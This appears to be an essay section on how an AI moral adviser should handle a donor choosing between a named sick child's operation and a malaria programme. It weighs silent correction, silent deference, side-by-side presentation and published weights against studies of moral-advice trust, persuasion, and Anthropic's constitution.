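An adviser could respond in four ways. It could silently correct the user's preference for an identified person, discounting it and recommending whatever saves the most lives without telling the user. It could silently match the user's preference, guessing which way they lean and recommending that. It could present the options side by side, with the same information about each, and let the user choose. Or it could apply published weights set by a body accountable for them, such as a health service or a charity's trustees.

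### One request, four answers

A user has $1,000 to give away. She asks whether to put it towards an operation for Leila, a six-year-old whose story and photograph she has seen online, or give it to a malaria prevention programme.

The operation would raise Leila's chance of survival from 10% to 90%. Many other people are giving to her appeal, so there is only a 10% chance that this gift will decide whether the operation goes ahead. On average, the gift would save 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 lives. The programme prevents one child's death for every $5,000, so the same $1,000 would save 0.2 lives there, two and a half times as many.

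| Policy | What the user reads | Who decides how much extra weight Leila gets |
|---|---|---|
| Silent correction | A recommendation to fund the programme, with no mention of her sympathy for Leila | The developer |
| Silent matching | A recommendation to fund the operation, because her message sounded fond of Leila | The adviser, by guessing what she wants |
| Side by side | Both estimates, what each gift would do, and the main reasons people have for choosing either | The user |
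| Published weights | The programme if an identified life counts double (0.16 against 0.2), the operation if it counts triple (0.24 against 0.2), and the name of the body that set the weight | The body that set the weight |

Silently correcting the preference and silently deferring to it lead to opposite advice, but in either case the user can't tell that the adviser has made a moral choice for her.

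The facts about the appeal could easily matter more than the weights. If her gift has more than a 25% chance of deciding whether the operation goes ahead, giving to the appeal saves more lives on average than giving to the programme. If the appeal closes tonight, is exactly $1,000 short and has no other donors left, her gift would save 0.8 lives on average, four times as many as the programme. An adviser that always steered people towards statistical lives would get that case badly wrong. An adviser should first ask how much money the appeal still needs and whether the programme can use more.

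### The case for correction

Money given to Leila would otherwise have let the programme save other children. Like the children a cot safety rule would protect, they have nobody to write an appeal for them. An adviser could make up for this by describing their prospects.

But those children have no special claim on this $1,000, which the user could have spent on a holiday, and Leila is not part of the conversation either. The adviser can speak up for the children without overruling the user if it describes the programme as clearly as the appeal describes Leila. Their absence is therefore a good argument for informing the user, but a weak one for correcting her preference without telling her. The argument is stronger when a hospital or a mining authority is spending money it holds for everyone, because the unidentified people then do have a claim on it.

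A second argument for correcting the preference is that many users would reject it if they thought about it. Someone who believes that every child matters equally but gives to Leila because of her photograph is acting against her own principles, and correction would help her follow them. The number of people in that position is uncertain. In Jenni and Loewenstein's research, participants kept only some of the tested preferences when they compared the options directly.

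*People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (Myers and Everett, 2025) includes a dilemma quite close to the $1,000 case. Simon has saved some money for charity. He can give it to a malaria charity that would save many children's lives, or help to buy a guide dog for a child at his son's school. Participants leaned towards the guide dog, although they saw both options together and the child who needed the dog was not in danger of dying. Across this dilemma and one about volunteering, 66.9% favoured helping the person closer to home, 21.9% favoured the greater good and 11.2% were unsure.

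These figures show that people do not automatically become impartial when they see what the alternative would achieve. They are weaker evidence about identification, because the classmate is both a particular child and a member of Simon's community. In the volunteering dilemma, the person closer to home was the volunteer's own mother, and most people would see her as more than an identified person.

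Correction could also make the user less generous. When Small and colleagues taught people about the identifiable-victim effect, those people gave less to Rokia and no more to anyone else. If the user would have given Leila's appeal the full $1,000 but feels less strongly about malaria, she may give the programme less. A $400 gift to the programme would save 0.08 lives on average, the same as her original gift, so if she gave less than $400, correcting her would mean fewer lives saved on average.

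The third argument is about scale. Individual donors make mistakes in different directions, and some of these cancel out, but copies of a model tend to make the same mistake. Suppose a million users ask about a gift like this one, and a slight bias towards named children in the model's advice moves 5% of the users from the programme to the operation. Their gifts would save about 6,000 fewer people (50,000 × 0.12).

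Mistaken corrections spread just as widely. If the programme actually prevented one death for every $20,000, the user's gift would save only 0.05 lives there, fewer than the operation would. If an adviser moved 50,000 such gifts to the programme because of the wrong estimate, about 1,500 more people would die. The programme might also receive more money than it could spend well. An adviser's scale is a good reason to check its estimates and to look for hidden preferences in either direction.

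### The case for deference

The user may have good reasons for sympathising with Leila. She is in much greater danger than almost any child the programme would protect, and contractualists think that can give her a stronger claim. The user may also share a town or church with Leila's family and feel some solidarity with them. An adviser that treated every preference for a named child as an error would ignore these reasons.

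However, danger and solidarity would count just as much if the appeal had no name or photograph. The adviser could ask the user whether she would still choose the operation for an unnamed child from the same town with the same illness. If she would, she probably has a reason like these. If she wouldn't, she may decide the photograph influenced her more than she would like, or she may be content to help the child who happened to move her.

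It is also her money. Few people think a private donor must put every dollar where it saves the most lives, and someone who may keep the $1,000 can surely give it to a sick child. But an adviser can respect her right to decide and still tell her what the alternative would achieve. If she asks which gift would save more lives and the adviser gives a vague answer to spare her feelings, it treats her as less able to decide than she is.

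With public money, the question is who has the authority to decide how much weight identified lives get. An official's sympathy for a trapped miner doesn't authorize her to spend other people's safety budget on him, but a software company has no obvious authority to forbid it either. Nobody elected the people who train language models, whereas NICE at least answers to a government that voters can remove, and it consulted a panel of citizens and published its reasons for overruling them.

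A supporter of correction can reply that every adviser has to weigh lives somehow, and that counting them equally is also a choice. That is true, so a developer has to choose a default. Equal weight is a reasonable one because it is easy to explain and does not depend on whose photograph draws the most sympathy. But the adviser should state that it is using equal weight, so that a public body with the authority to choose differently can do so.

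Finally, correcting everyone in the same way could suppress the kind of reasonable disagreement that Norman Daniels described. If 60% of informed donors would choose the programme and 40% the operation, an adviser that always recommended the more popular option could push the operation's share towards zero. Children like Leila would then lose most of their support, even though the donors had not reached agreement.

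Not all disagreement deserves this protection. Some of the 40% might believe that the programme wastes its money, and if they are wrong, the adviser should tell them so. It can correct a false belief about what a gift would do and still accept that people who know the facts may weigh them differently.

### Whose preference would the adviser follow?

Deferring to people's intuitions is harder because researchers disagree about what those intuitions are. The original Rokia experiment found a strong preference for a named child, but the larger recent studies mostly found none. An adviser that imitated donors in the original experiment would often recommend Leila's operation when one that imitated donors in the later studies would not.

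A model's advice might also reflect its own tendencies rather than the user's. Some of the models Raiyan tested favoured the named child far more strongly than people do on average, while others favoured the statistical victims. If their advice followed the same pattern, a user could get a different answer by switching to another company's product, even though her values had not changed. Raiyan's first experiment included a version about how much someone else should donate, which is closer to advice, but the headline result gives no separate figure for it.

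The user's message is not a reliable guide to her preference either. She may describe Leila at length because she prefers her, or because the appeal supplied those details and the programme's website had only a table. She has asked for advice, which suggests that she has not made up her mind. Raiyan points out that a model that tends to agree with its users might amplify the emphasis in their messages. In that case, an adviser that followed her apparent preference without saying so would favour whichever charity had written the more moving appeal.

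### An adviser that asks

In *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, the philosophers Giubilini and Savulescu (2017) proposed software that would ask users what they thought right in various situations, work out principles from their answers, and rank their options by how well each fitted those principles. They modelled it on Roderick Firth's "ideal observer", an imaginary judge who knows every non-moral fact and is impartial, unemotional and consistent. Unlike Firth's observer, the adviser would start from its user's values.

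The adviser would recommend the malaria programme to a strict utilitarian. If a user gave extra weight to people in mortal danger, the adviser would need to know how much. It could ask her how many unidentified children a programme would have to save before she preferred that programme to saving one child like Leila. If she said two, the adviser would rank the malaria programme first, because it saves two and a half times as many lives as the operation. If she said four, the adviser would rank the operation first.

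The user might dislike the result. Giubilini and Savulescu see such a reaction as useful, because it could lead her to revise either her principles or her judgement about the case until the two fit together, a state philosophers call reflective equilibrium. They give the example of someone who wants to do as much good as possible and learns that this means giving away half their income. That person might decide to give a third instead, or conclude that they are not a utilitarian. Likewise, the user might find that she cares about numbers less than she thought, or that she had let one photograph influence her too much.

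This adviser is less neutral than it looks. Giubilini and Savulescu regard emotions as useful but unreliable shortcuts, and want the software to help people live up to the principles they consciously hold. So when the user's sympathy for Leila conflicts with her principle that all children matter equally, the adviser will tend to side with the principle. That suits someone who regards the sympathy as a distraction, but not someone who thinks compassion for particular people is a large part of what makes giving worthwhile and has never put that into words.

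Giubilini and Savulescu would also let a panel of moral experts set basic limits on the advice, such as a ban on recommending theft. Somebody would have to choose the experts, which raises the question of authority again. But a ban on theft is much less controversial than a rule about how much Leila's danger should count, so the experts could set the ban and let users decide how much weight to give her danger.

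They also suggest that the adviser could use personal stories to encourage empathy. That would need care here, because Leila has a story and the children the programme will save do not. The adviser could describe a child who recovered from malaria last year, but it should make clear that this child is an example and will not receive the money.

Researchers have since begun trying to build such advisers. *Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor* describes one that combines several language models. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* reports a common criticism of the original idea, that moral values change with experience and circumstances and do not form a fixed set of rules. These critics want advisers to help people think through a dilemma without acting as an authority on the answer.

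### Do people trust impartial advisers?

Myers and Everett ran four preregistered studies on how people regard moral advice from humans and from AI, with 2,604 participants in the United Kingdom. The study that included Simon's dilemma had 1,030 participants. Each gave their own view of a dilemma, then read a recommendation from an adviser described as either a human expert or an AI. The adviser recommended either serving the greater good or, in dilemmas like Simon's, honoring the special duties people have to those close to them. Other dilemmas asked whether to kill one person to save several.

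Myers and Everett found that participants trusted AI advisers less than human ones who gave the same advice (a standardised coefficient of 0.29). They also trusted advisers who recommended the greater good less than those who did not (0.42). Both effects are small to medium by the usual standards. Even among participants who agreed with the recommendation, those advised by an AI expected to agree with their adviser less often in future than those advised by a human.

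In dilemmas like Simon's, however, the distrust of impartial advisers seems to have come from disagreement with their advice. Once Myers and Everett accounted for participants' own views, whether the adviser had recommended the greater good made no significant difference to trust. The distrust remained only in the dilemmas about killing. A developer therefore has little reason to fear that users who agree with a recommendation to fund malaria prevention will distrust the AI for being impartial. Users who disagree may well trust it less, but they would probably also distrust a friend who gave the same advice.

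Another of the studies, with 377 people, suggests that users may read impartiality into an answer that recommends nothing. Participants compared four advisers' judgements about whether an employee should kill one colleague to stop a bomb from killing the others. They were told that at least one adviser was an AI, and 48.5% picked the one who always approved of the killing as most likely to be an AI. A user who already expects an AI to care only about numbers may see the figures 0.08 and 0.2 as a hint to abandon Leila. The AI adviser could reduce that risk by adding that many thoughtful people would still choose the operation, and explaining why.

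Myers and Everett also see a possible advantage in AI advisers. People may avoid recommending an unpopular option because it would make them seem cold, but an AI might at least raise it. A friend might hesitate to mention malaria nets to someone who is upset about Leila because it could hurt their friendship, which isn't a concern for a model.

### How far people follow the advice

Distrust does not seem to stop people from following an AI's moral advice. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) tested this with everyday conflicts between self-interest and consideration for others. In one, someone promises to sell an uncle a laptop for $200, then finds a buyer who would pay $300.

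In the first study, 189 people read advice written by GPT-4o. Some believed it came from ChatGPT, and others believed it came from a man with a doctorate in philosophy. Participants rated the philosopher as more reliable, but the advice influenced them no more when they believed it was his. On a 100-point scale, people who read the selfish advice made judgements about 13 points more selfish than people who read the considerate advice.

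The second study, with 490 people, tested whether an adviser's past performance mattered. Participants judged a dilemma, then asked a chatbot their own questions. It gave some people helpful answers and others absurd ones, such as recommending daily interpretive dance to someone whose teammates were not doing their share of the work. When the chatbot then gave sensible-looking advice about the original dilemma, people changed their answers just as much after the absurd conversations as after the helpful ones. The average change, counting changes in either direction, was 18.5 points.

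In the third study, 663 people were advised to take the selfish option. Some got plausible reasons, some got only a recommendation and a summary of the dilemma, and some got ridiculous reasons, such as a warning that laptops might become sentient and feel underappreciated. The recommendation without reasons moved people about 7 points towards the selfish option, while the ridiculous reasons moved them about 7 points away from it. Giving plausible reasons was not significantly more persuasive than giving no reasons.

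Landes and colleagues conclude that people follow an AI's moral recommendation if it "seems good enough", and pay little attention to the argument for it. That may be too strong, because the published averages imply that people moved about 10 points after reading plausible reasons and 7 after reading none, and a larger study might show that this gap is real. People who read plausible reasons were also more likely to say that the reasons had made them rethink. But Krügel and colleagues, who used a dilemma about sacrificing someone, also found that ChatGPT's advice was no more persuasive with a short justification than without one.

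Landes and colleagues tested only everyday dilemmas with fairly low stakes, and participants did not have to act on their answers. Even so, the results are a reason for caution about both silent policies. A recommendation would probably influence the user even if she said she distrusted AI, and adding a reason would not guarantee that she examined it. An adviser meant to leave the choice to her should therefore describe both gifts before it recommends either, and give its opinion only if she asks.

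Philosophers have several objections to taking moral conclusions on trust. Landes and colleagues give the example of someone who believes that eating meat is wrong only because a friend or a priest says so. This person may not understand why it is wrong, may struggle with the next moral question, and is not really acting on their own values. The objections are much weaker for factual questions. Accepting a well-supported estimate that a programme prevents one death for every $5,000 is as sensible as accepting a physicist's word about states of matter. The user can rely on the adviser for the figures 0.08 and 0.2 and still decide for herself how much Leila's danger should count.

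### Writing both descriptions fairly

An adviser that makes no recommendation still has to describe the two gifts, and it may be very good at making one of them attractive. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) compared short social media appeals written by GPT-4.5 with appeals written by people. Participants in the United States saw six posts for six cancer charities and could divide a 10-cent bonus between the charities and themselves.

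| | Human writers | Average share of the bonus for each human-written post | Average share for each GPT-4.5 post |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, 658 participants | Students and graduates trained in behavioural science | 12.7% | 14.2% |
| Second experiment, 642 participants | Members of the public, with $10 prizes for the ten best posts | 10.5% | 13.3% |

The model's advantage was worth less than a third of a cent per post, and nobody compared the model with professional fundraisers. Caffier and colleagues also tried adapting posts to the reader's age, sex, politics and religion. This raised donations from 11.1% to 13.7% of the bonus in the second experiment, but did not raise them in the first. In both experiments, posts adapted to the wrong kind of reader raised less than correctly adapted ones.

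The experiments show that better wording can shift money between causes when everything else is similar, though they did not compare named victims with statistical ones. If an adviser wrote a lively paragraph about Leila and a dull one about malaria, it could sway the user without recommending anything. Removing Leila's story would be unfair in the other direction, since how ill she is and what the operation would do for her are relevant.

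*BAIT*'s annotation rules offer a workable standard. Annotators marked a personal story as a source of bias only if the article's argument relied on it and the wider figures were missing or played down. By that standard, the adviser can tell Leila's story as long as it gives the programme's results equal prominence. A developer could test this by swapping the details, so that the named child has malaria and the surgical programme is described only with statistics, and checking whether the adviser still favours the named child in its descriptions.

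### What Anthropic's rules imply

Anthropic trains its Claude models using *Claude's Constitution* (2026), a published statement of the principles it wants them to follow. In it, Anthropic says it does not want Claude to flatter users or encourage reliance that they would not "endorse on reflection". It describes flattery and manipulation as corrosive, and paternalism and moralising as disrespectful.

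Both silent policies fit these principles badly. Recommending Leila's operation because the user seems to want that answer is close to flattery. Steering the user towards the programme without revealing that the adviser has discounted her sympathy is paternalistic and arguably manipulative. Lecturing her that it is irrational to care about Leila would be open about the correction but still moralising. A side-by-side answer avoids all these problems.

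Anthropic also asks Claude to consider the interests of people other than those it is working for. In a negotiation, for example, Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing that side's interests. The children whom the programme would save are further removed, since they will never take part in the conversation. The same concern would still give Claude a reason to mention them, but not clearly a reason to overrule the user for their sake.

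Critics doubt that a company should settle such matters. A commentary in Lawfare argues that the constitution reflects the values of Western, educated, rich and democratic societies, with the independent individual at the centre. It also notes that Anthropic wants Claude to be reticent about contested political and social questions. How much a government should spend on rescue instead of prevention can be such a question, though whether the user should help Leila hardly is. On government spending, an adviser can decline to say how much weight a trapped miner deserves, but it should still state plainly that the safety equipment would save more lives.

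Anthropic also gives Claude more specific guidelines on subjects such as medical advice, and says these should never conflict with the constitution. In the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Shany objects that it is unclear what sources the guidelines draw on or how they rank against each other. If a guideline ever specified how a model should weigh a current patient against future ones, the public would need to know who wrote it and why.

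Published weights are more appropriate when a health service or safety agency is using the model, because these bodies have the authority to set them and their decisions affect people who have no say in the conversation. Anthropic's rules allow this, since a business or public body that builds a service on Claude can change many of Claude's default behaviours. Claude will generally follow an instruction that has a plausible legitimate purpose, even without a stated reason.

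The same arrangement could also hide the weights. Anthropic tells Claude to assume that users may be unable to see its instructions. If a children's hospital told its donation assistant to put named patients first, the user with $1,000 might take the assistant's advice as impartial. The assistant should tell her that it is applying the hospital's priorities and show her where the hospital has published them. If the hospital has not published them, it cannot be held accountable for them, and the assistant should instead describe both gifts and let her decide.
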